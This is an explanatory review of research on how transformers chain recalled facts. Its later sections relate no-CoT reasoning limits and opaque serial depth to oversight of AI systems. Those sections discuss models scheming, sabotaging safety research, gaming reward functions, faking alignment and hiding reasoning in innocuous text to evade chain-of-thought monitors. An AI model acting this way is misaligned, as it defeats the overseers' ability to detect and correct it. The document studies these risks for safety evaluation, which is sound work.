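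### A consistent representation of the bridge entity

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to find out why the model can eventually answer Carl's question. The logit lens suggested that the first hop ends around layer 5, where the bridge entity is clearly readable at the token for the first relation. In later layers, the answer appears at the token for the second relation.

They started with a question from the training set, such as where Greta's teacher was born. They then ran a single-hop prompt with the same bridge entity as its answer, such as "Anna's boss is", and replaced the state that represented Boris in the original question with this prompt's layer-5 state. If the model still answers "Lisbon", it represents Boris in much the same way whichever fact led to him. They also replaced the state at the last token with one from a question with a different answer, to make sure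 the model didn't already hold the answer there.

Early in training, these replacements usually failed. Those from practised facts began to work first, at about the time accuracy rose on questions like Anna's. Those from unpractised facts, such as the one about Carl's boss, began to work later, along with accuracy on questions like Carl's. Overwriting the layer-5 state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model was using that state.

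The consistent representation and the improvement appear at the same time, which is what one would expect if the upper layers can find Boris's birthplace only when he is represented in a familiar form. An unpractised first fact would then become usable once it produced that form. The timing doesn't prove, however, that the consistent representation causes the improvement.

### What the upper layers learn

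The model completes the first hop of Emil's question but has difficulty with the second because of how it learned where Dora was born. When the prompt is "Dora was born in", the lower layers find Oslo by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output token. In Emil's question, the upper layers receive Dora instead of Oslo. They would have to combine Dora with "birthplace" to find Oslo, which training never required them to do for this fact.

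To check this, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final hidden state h(8) from the state after layer 5 with a single matrix A:

h(8) ≈ A h(5)

For single-hop prompts, the prediction was almost perfect on held-out examples, so the upper layers were doing little more than a fixed linear conversion. For two-hop questions, the prediction was clearly worse, as expected if the upper layers were still combining the bridge entity with the second relation.

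These results change the explanation that Balesni and colleagues proposed. The representation of Dora at layer 5 works well for her practised facts, so it can be the output of one lookup and still serve as the input to another. But the layers that receive it lack a copy of her birthplace.

The mismatch exists, but it affects the copy of the fact in the lower layers. Zhang and colleagues compared the layer-5 state for a bridge entity with the layer-1 state produced when the model reads that entity's token. Their cosine similarity was −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no resemblance. The lower layers store Dora's birthplace, but even if they could run again, they probably couldn't use the layer-5 state for Dora to retrieve it.

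### Two repairs

If this diagnosis is right, there are two ways to fix the model. One is to train the upper layers on the missing facts in the form they use. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 5 and above a little further on the unpractised facts, giving those layers hidden states for the entity and the relation instead of tokens. In effect, this stored the second copy of the facts that ordinary training had not produced. Accuracy on questions like Emil's and Farah's rose substantially, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions.

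This may explain why Balesni and colleagues failed when they trained birthplace facts into layers 12 to 24 of Llama. Those layers were a suitable place for the facts, but the model still learned them from text containing the name "Hay", not from the kind of hidden state that the first hop produces. The comparison is only suggestive because the models are very different and training in stages also damaged Llama's recall.

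The other fix is to use the model's lower layers twice. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so each stored fact is available for either hop. The shared weights also push the model to represent a bridge entity in the same way as an input token, and the cosine similarity between the two representations rose from −0.003 to 0.81.

| Model and training data | Both facts practised | Only the second practised | Only the first practised | Neither practised |
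|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, natural language | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, natural language | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The natural-language rows use sentences about real entities from Wikidata5M, a public dataset. Looping helped a lot there too, but the models still did clearly worse when the second fact was unpractised. Reusing the layers therefore removed most, but not all, of the problem in these experiments.

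### Recurrent depth and longer chains

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (*Loop, Think, & Generalize*, April 2026) studied models with recurrent depth, also called looped transformers, on the same two-hop task. They trained a four-layer block and ran it one, two, four or eight times per forward pass.

When its four-layer block ran only once, the model was an ordinary four-layer transformer and never learned to chain two unpractised facts. It made clear progress with two runs and learned faster with four, taking about 2,000 passes through the data instead of 7,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which uses as much computation as running the block twice, also failed, so the benefit came from sharing weights and not simply from extra depth.

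The model that ran its layers four times learned in three stages. It first memorised the training data, then generalised to new questions about practised facts. It succeeded with unpractised facts only after mastering those questions, long after it had memorised the training data.

The design bears on the mismatch hypothesis because these models use the same table of vectors to read input tokens and to score possible output tokens. The version without repetition still failed, so giving an entity the same vector at both ends of the network is not enough to make it reusable in the middle.

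Longer chains are harder for ordinary models. The number of layers Yao and colleagues' models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, which makes sense if each hop needs its own layers with their own copies of the facts. The amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. One plausible reason is that the number of possible chains does too. If each entity has 20 relations, then 400 two-hop chains, 8,000 three-hop chains and 160,000 four-hop chains start from it.

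Kohli and colleagues trained looped models on chains of increasing length, a curriculum they took from Yao and colleagues. They added longer chains only once the model reached 95% accuracy on the current length. The four-layer block, run eight times, learned chains of up to 16 hops. With more repetitions at test time, the trained model could answer questions with up to 24 hops.

Part of that reach came from training on longer chains. When every model was trained on chains of at most 12 hops, a block trained with six repetitions could handle up to 14 hops, and one trained with eight repetitions could handle up to 19. Most of the training steps went into discovering the rule. A model trained with a varying number of repetitions needed over 1.3 million steps to master chains of up to four hops, but few additional steps to reach 19 hops.

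Extra repetitions help only up to a point. The right answer's lead over its strongest competitor first grows and then shrinks, a problem known as overthinking. Longer chains have a smaller maximum lead, so very long chains fail first. These experiments give a clear reason why recurrent depth could help a model such as GPT-6 Astra, but they can't show how much it helps, because the models tested are tiny and learned only chains of symbols.

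### The identity bridge

Looping changes the architecture, but changing the training data can also help a model connect the two roles of a bridge entity. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added examples they call identity bridges, in which the model reads "Hay" and has to output "Hay". These examples link Hay as an input to Hay as an output without teaching any new fact.

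Lin and colleagues trained models only on single-hop facts, so neither fact in a two-hop question had been used in such a question during training. Without identity bridges, the models failed. The researchers also replaced "Hay" in "Hay, birthplace" with the hidden state that a model produced for "Russ, spouse". The model never gave the right city, so the hidden state did not work as a substitute for the name. With identity bridges, models answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly on the simplest version of the task.

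Lin and colleagues made the task more complex by increasing the number of first relations, such as spouse, boss and teacher, from one to nine. Accuracy fell for every design they tested, including models in the styles of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. When they kept identity bridges for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely matched the proportion they kept. The models had apparently not learned a general rule that an entity is the same whether they read it or produce it.

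### A shortcut without a shared document

Lin and colleagues argue that these models often succeed without reasoning in two steps. They analysed a much simpler model with a single layer, which gives every input token a row of scores for the possible outputs and adds the rows together:

scores = S(Russ) + S(spouse) + S(birthplace)

The row for "Hay" has to give high scores to Hay, because of the identity bridge, and to Showing, because of the birthplace fact. The row for "Russ" has to give a high score to Hay. Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which rows share patterns, so the row for "Russ" comes to resemble the row for "Hay" and also gives Showing a high score. The row for "birthplace" then raises the score of every city and lowers the score of every person, so Showing gets the highest score.

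This model has built a direct association between Russ and Showing, although no training example contained both, and it never looks up Hay's birthplace. It can't distinguish different word orders, since the sum is the same in any order. The formula also suggests why complexity hurts. If Russ's spouse, boss and teacher were born in different cities, his row favours all three cities, and the row for "spouse" can't select the right one for each person.

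GPT-2-style models resembled the one-layer model in the structure of their output scores and in how their accuracy fell as complexity rose. Starting with smaller random weights or using more weight decay kept accuracy higher. Under those conditions, the hidden states for "Russ, spouse" also moved closer to those for "Hay" from layer to layer, which looks more like real identification of the bridge entity.

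Such associations weaken one argument for testing with invented facts. Balesni and colleagues kept Russ and Showing in separate documents so that the model could not answer correctly from a direct link between them. Lin and colleagues show that a model can build such a link from the two single-hop facts. Using separate documents prevents the model from memorising a sentence that contains both names, but the model may still reach the answer without using the bridge entity.

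It is less clear that large models do this. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single-hop facts and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". On questions that the models had learned to answer, the author's birthplace became more probable even though the prompt didn't mention an author. They take this as evidence of a direct link between novel and city. But because only a person can be born in a city, a capable model might infer that the prompt refers to the novel's author, then identify the author and recall the birthplace as two separate steps.

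Lin and colleagues also suggest that pretraining already provides something like identity bridges, because ordinary models can repeat a word on request. But this ability can't be enough for combining new facts. In the first experiment by Balesni and colleagues, the training answer to "In which city was Hay born?" repeated the name ("Hay was born in Showing"), yet the model still failed on the two-hop question. Copying a name from the prompt may use a different mechanism from recognising the same person in a hidden state.

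### What the theorems prove

Lin and colleagues proved that long training of their one-layer model leads to correct two-hop answers with identity bridges and wrong answers without them. In March 2026, Xu, Yan and Zhang proved similar results in *Feature Resemblance* for a one-layer transformer whose attention weights are also trainable, and showed that a limited number of training steps is enough.

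They treat two-hop reasoning as a form of analogy. If two things share one property, the model transfers another property from one to the other. For example, a chair and a sofa are both for resting, and a sofa is furniture, so a chair is probably furniture. In the two-hop case, "Russ, spouse" and the identity bridge for Hay both lead to the output "Hay". The model therefore learns similar internal vectors for Russ and Hay, and Hay's birthplace carries over to Russ.

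Let a and b be the input vectors for Russ and Hay, V the matrix that attention applies to them, and N the number of such pairs. The theorems state that:

- With identity bridges, the cosine similarity of Va and Vb approaches 1, and the model makes no errors on the two-hop test.
- Without them, the similarity approaches 0 and the error rate is 1 − 1/N, which is what guessing would give.

In both cases, the model fits its training data. The proofs assume that all input vectors start at right angles to one another, that these vectors are very long compared with the number of facts, and that the initial weights and learning rate are small. Training updates the attention layer first, then the output layer. The first theorem also requires the first-hop facts and identity bridges to appear many times more often than the second-hop facts. The model's only non-linear layer is the softmax in its attention.

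Xu and colleagues then trained a GPT-2 model in the normal way, without meeting all these conditions. It scored 99.7% with identity bridges and 0% without them.

Their test isn't quite a two-hop question, however, because the prompt contains only the subject and the second relation. The prompt is "Russ, birthplace", which literally means Russ's own birthplace, yet "Showing" is counted as correct. A model that relied on this mechanism would give Hay's birthplace both when asked where Russ was born and when asked the two-hop question. The theorems explain how a property can spread between similar representations, which may contribute to two-hop answers, but they don't show that a transformer can perform two lookups in sequence.

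Xu and colleagues also proved that the order of training matters. In their analogy task, the model has to learn that two things are similar before it learns a property of one of them. In the opposite order, it fits all the facts but doesn't transfer the property to the other thing. The order mattered less in pretrained models. A small Llama model that learned the similarity last still got 53% of the analogies right, compared with 73% when it learned everything together.

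### Why one natural fact makes a difference

The small models' behaviour suggests why Llama could sometimes combine an invented first fact with a natural second one, which was the most puzzling result with invented facts. Suppose Llama learns an unpractised first fact, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It learned who created Scala during pretraining, where some texts probably refer to the language by a description and then mention its creator. If so, Llama already has a copy of that second fact in its upper layers, and asking who created Nadia's favourite language resembles the question about Carl's boss. A question that combines two invented facts resembles the one about Farah's boss, which the small models never learned to answer without looping or extra training.

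This would also explain why Llama succeeded on only about 31% of the pairs it knew, since some natural facts may have appeared as second hops many times in pretraining and others hardly ever. The large gap between countries and years on SOCRATES is also consistent with this explanation if pretraining text combines facts about countries more often, as Yang and colleagues suggest. Confirming the explanation would require counting how often each fact appears as a second hop in a model's training data.

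The theorems on training order fit less well. Llama learned who created Scala long before it was trained on any text linking Nadia to Scala. On a strict reading of the theorems, this property should not have carried over to Nadia, because Llama learned it before it learned the similarity between her and Scala. Either the rule is weaker in pretrained models, as the 53% suggests, or Llama was doing something other than transferring properties between similar vectors.

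Results from the small models predict failure when the first fact is natural and the second is invented, as with Emil's question. Feng and colleagues found this combination harder, but OLMo still ranked the invented mayor of Tokyo behind only about two of the 19 other names on average. Ranking names is easier than producing the answer, which explains some of the difference. Still, a model with no usable copy of the fact in its upper layers should have ranked the names at random.

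Fine-tuning a pretrained model can evidently store part of a new fact where the second lookup happens. When Feng and colleagues froze OLMo's lower layers, forcing it to store the fact in higher layers, it did better. This is consistent with the first repair by Zhang and colleagues.

It doesn't explain why storing the second fact higher up helped with Tokyo but not with Hay. This may be because Tokyo is familiar. OLMo has seen it in many contexts and probably represents it in much the same way in all of them. In the artificial world, each entity is the answer to about 20 facts, and a consistent representation still took long training to emerge. Hay is the answer to only one fact, so Llama may never have formed a representation of him that works outside that fact.

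An experiment could separate these explanations by using two invented facts about a familiar bridge entity, such as that Russ's favourite city is Tokyo and that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe. If a model can name the mayor of Russ's favourite city but not the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the unfamiliar bridge entity, here the spouse, is itself an obstacle. If the model fails on both, the more likely cause is that neither fact has appeared in a two-hop question.

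### From small models to large ones

The small models are a much better guide to which facts should combine than to how often they will. Their results suggest that the training history of the second fact matters more than that of the first, and the fine-tuning results in Llama and OLMo are consistent with this. The small models' scores of zero don't generalize, since OLMo partly succeeded.

Some of the differences favour large models. They have dozens of layers, so they have more room to store the same fact more than once. Real facts are also connected in ways that random symbols are not, so a model can often use related knowledge to narrow down an answer. Pretraining text uses facts in many more ways than a fixed set of three-token and four-token sequences does.

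But the small models often needed thousands of passes through the same data to learn to combine facts, far more than developers use in pretraining. That may matter less if ordinary text combines facts often enough, since Wang and colleagues found that a high ratio of two-hop questions to facts removes most of the delay. Nobody knows that ratio for web text. In the first experiment by Balesni and colleagues, it was 0.5 (450 two-hop questions to 900 practised facts), compared with 7.2 in the artificial world. At a ratio of 0.5, their models might well have failed on new questions about practised facts too.

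The mismatch between inputs and outputs may also be milder in large models. Biran and colleagues corrected many wrong answers by back-patching, which copies hidden states from later layers into earlier ones, though some of those corrections could have been accidental. Their result suggests that the early layers of a pretrained model can often recognise a bridge entity in the form that later layers produce.

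## What two-hop scores say about longer unwritten reasoning

Two-hop scores matter for oversight only if they help predict how well a model can do longer reasoning without writing it down, such as working out how to get past a security check.

### Trivia as a stand-in for planning

The main argument for two-hop questions is that a model without a shortcut can't begin the second step until it has finished the first. Many other tests lack this property. Balesni and colleagues point to research in which models learned to do arithmetic with most of the written steps removed, and note that a model can sometimes do arithmetic in parallel. Success on such a task therefore doesn't show that the model ran a long sequence of steps.

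The argument against is that dangerous reasoning may look quite different from answering two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model in training might look for flaws to exploit in its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, or might reason about how its developers evaluate it so that it can convincingly pretend to share their goals. In both cases most of the relevant facts might be in the prompt, and models are much better at linking facts given there than facts they have to recall. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables listing the possible facts for each hop, and repeated the question and tables, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop questions. Models that had to recall the facts scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions.

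A reader of Greenblatt's January 2026 post asked what threat the n-hop tests were meant to represent, suggesting that a model planning to sabotage AI research would surely have seen the relevant facts together somewhere in training. Greenblatt replied that models had been bad at chaining facts, and that this might reflect a more general weakness within a single forward pass. He conceded that it was unclear what n-hop reasoning would correspond to in scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims. He expects that when a misaligned model has its best opportunities for sabotage or escape, the facts it needs won't be in the prompt, but will be much more closely associated than those in his questions.

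The experiments on small models support Greenblatt's second point. Those models combined facts best when the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. Writing about computer security often mentions a log file, then the person who reads it, then what that person does in response, whereas hardly any text connects an inventor's age at death to a chemical element. Trivia scores therefore probably understate how well a model can combine facts that people often reason about together.

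Facts about a particular company could be an exception. Suppose a model learned from one document which team runs a server, and from another that this team doesn't check its logs at weekends. Those facts are more like the pairs of invented facts that fine-tuned models failed to combine.

### Unwritten reasoning measured in minutes

Testing a model on many kinds of task is another way to find out how much it can do without a CoT. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) reports results for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. These cover maths, coding, knowledge, software tool use and safety-related tasks, such as reasoning about scheming. The main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. It was borrowed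 from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

*Think Fast* used prompts written for each benchmark and constraints on the output format to stop models from reasoning before they answered. This is easy to enforce when the answer is a single letter but harder for code, because a model can reason in the comments. The prompt for one coding benchmark therefore forbids comments and any planning inside print statements or text variables. The paper's headline results use only the 32 benchmarks with short answers, which take very few forward passes. Adding the longer tasks changes the trend little.

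The human times are for a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Ward and colleagues had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and a and b are the fitted constants. The curve crosses 50% where ln t = a/b, so the time horizon is exp(a/b).

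They also measured each question's difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, attempted each question eight times with a CoT, and they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved. The horizon in tokens is the difficulty at which a model without a CoT succeeds half the time.

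| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

For comparison, Ward and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that the time horizon for software tasks with a CoT doubled every 182 days. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged. Ward and colleagues say this is because most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning, not from more reasoning in each forward pass.

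The projections are very uncertain. At the slow end of the interval, the horizon would be almost 10 minutes in 2030. At the fast end, it would double every 167 days from 3 minutes in mid-2026 and reach about 10 hours by the start of 2030. When Ward and colleagues used only tasks with measured human times, the doubling time hardly changed, at 349 days, but its interval widened to 166–1,883 days, or roughly six months to five years.

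A three-minute horizon is an average over tasks, and models do far better or far worse on some of them than the average suggests. A model with that horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything a person can do in three minutes of thinking. Someone who knows Tesla's age at death and the periodic table needs only a few seconds to name radon as the element with that atomic number, yet Gemini 3 Pro failed 40% of such questions even with filler. In a simpler example from a reader of Ward and colleagues' post, GPT-5.5 can't reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with a word without a CoT, even with numbers below 100. Chained recall seems to be one of models' weak points, so a low two-hop score is a poor basis for predicting how a model will do on other tasks without a CoT.

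### A separate estimate from mathematics

Anthropic published a similar measurement for mathematics alone in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, using problems that Greenblatt had compiled and his estimates of their difficulty. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both had a no-CoT horizon of around 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem five times, and 2.4 minutes when it didn't. Repeating the problem thus lengthened the horizon by about as much as nearly six months of progress would, at one doubling every 373 days.

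These figures are so close to the 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 partly by coincidence. Anthropic tested different models on one subject and used a different set of difficulty estimates. The trend for mathematics alone may also differ from one that pools mathematics with knowledge questions and code, since Ward and colleagues found doubling times of 246 to 387 days when they analysed each domain separately.

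Anthropic's report also shows how memorised answers can distort a time horizon. Opus 4.6 scored highly without a CoT on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, although most of the problems take experienced people at least 10 minutes. Anthropic attributes the score to problems that had leaked into the training data. Taken at face value, it would imply a horizon several times longer than 3.3 minutes. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, so their headline figure is an imperfect measure of reasoning.

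### Success that does not fall steadily with task length

A single horizon summarises a model well only if the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A reader of Ward and colleagues' post noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks that take people less than a minute and on tasks that take about an hour, but poorly on five-minute tasks.

Another reader traced the good results on long tasks to a single benchmark. In the headline set, every task longer than half an hour came from SHADE-Arena, in which the model reads a record of another AI agent's actions and judges whether the agent was sabotaging its work. The score is the share of sabotage the model catches when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of innocent records.

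A long record takes a person a long time to read, but a transformer processes all the record's tokens in parallel. The time a person takes on this task probably reflects the amount of reading more than the number of steps that must happen in order. A two-hop question has almost nothing to read but requires two steps in a strict order. If so, a model could have a long horizon on reading records and still fail two-hop questions.

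Two of the researchers replied that the full set of benchmarks has more long tasks and gives a similar trend. They estimated uncertainty by rerunning the analysis 10,000 times on random samples of the benchmarks, and many of those samples leave out SHADE-Arena. They also removed each benchmark in turn. SHADE-Arena was among the most influential, but removing it didn't materially change the conclusions about the doubling time. The reader answered that closely related versions of SHADE-Arena should be removed together.

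The reply is a reasonable defence of the 3-minute figure, because the point where a logistic curve crosses 50% depends mostly on tasks near that point. It is a weaker defence of the projection of 25 minutes by 2030, since the headline set has too few tasks of that length to show with much confidence that a model had reached that horizon.

### Opaque serial depth

Time horizons describe what current models do when tested. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead calculate what they call opaque serial depth, the number of sequential steps a model's design allows between one readable point and the next.

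They treat a neural network as a circuit made of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output, so operations that can run side by side don't add up. Many circuits can compute the same function f, and the definition uses the shallowest:

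depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuit's size must grow no faster than polynomially with the network's parameter count, which excludes a table that lists the output for every possible input. Researchers also have to decide which points count as interpretable. In an ordinary language model these are the input and output tokens, including any written CoT, so opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

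Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the results (2 steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time) and applies an activation function (1 step), for a total of 4.
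- The output multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the results (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. They did the same for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest input each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

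For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling T raises the bound by only 8 steps, so filler tokens add almost no depth.

Each step is a tiny piece of arithmetic, so thousands of them are less reasoning than they may sound. Adding up the 1,152 numbers in a hidden state of the smallest model takes 11 steps, and a single layer takes about 170. The total also depends on what counts as a step. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step. Their rough formula for standard transformers gives about 2,000 steps for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the figure in the table.

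Depth is more useful for comparing designs. Among open models that write out their chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. If a model instead fed its hidden states back into its first layer for 1,000 steps of reasoning, its depth would be 1,000 times that of one forward pass.

All these figures are upper bounds. Any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on depth, but finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the true depth could be much lower. The calculation also uses only the model's design, so a Gemma model with random weights has the same bound as the trained one, even though it can't answer any questions.

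The bound rules out computations that need more steps, but it doesn't show which shorter ones a model has learned. Two lookups fit well within the depth of current models, as their successes on two-hop questions show, so the total number of steps available is unlikely to explain a failure on such a question. The earlier explanations, such as a fact being stored in too early a layer or never being used as a second hop in training, concern what the layers have learned.

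Training can therefore improve a model's unwritten reasoning without changing its depth. For example, Sheffield and colleagues discuss methods that train a model to do several steps of its CoT in one forward pass. Low two-hop scores could stop being reassuring after further training, even if the architecture stays the same. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking depth alongside no-CoT performance. Depth is also useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins.

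### What dangerous planning would have to reveal

A plan too long for one forward pass of a standard transformer has to pass through written tokens, whatever the model's two-hop score, and training can't change that. But it is hard to know which plans are that long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theoretical result about planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits can't solve this planning problem in general if their depth grows only logarithmically with its size. The result describes how depth must grow with problem size, so it doesn't show whether a particular plan to sabotage a company needs more than the few thousand steps in one pass of Gemma.

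Evidence about shorter plans has to come from tests. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little for long-term scheming, such as deciding to collude with other copies of the model. These are judgements about what the tasks require, and the benchmarks don't test them directly.

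Anthropic made a similar argument in its February 2026 risk report, concluding that Opus 4.6 is probably too weak at unwritten reasoning to work out a complex sabotage plan repeatedly without easily detectable signs. The model would have to work out the plan each time because it couldn't write it down for later use. Anthropic based this conclusion on the no-CoT mathematics results and on sabotage tests with the model's written reasoning monitored or switched off. The sabotage tests are closer to the behaviour of concern than two-hop trivia questions are.

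The argument covers only complex plans, and Anthropic says that some of its threat scenarios don't require them. For example, a model could do slightly worse work on tasks that involve safety research. For simple, scattered actions like this, Anthropic relies mainly on other evidence, including its checks for hidden goals.

METR (2025) raised a related concern when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4. It thought the model could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. But if training had given a model a harmful habit, the model could act on it without first working out a plan, so neither a low two-hop score nor a short time horizon would rule out such a habit.

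Even if a model needs to write out its reasoning, a monitor may not understand what it writes. Ward and colleagues describe their horizon as a lower bound on hidden reasoning, because a model might learn to encode some of its reasoning in harmless-looking text.

Finally, results from standard transformers may not carry over to new designs. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reuses its layers, and Sheffield and colleagues report that its CoT is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, though the cause is unclear. In its sabotage report, Anthropic lists changes that would cast doubt on the report's argument, including a mechanism that moves dramatically more reasoning out of readable text.
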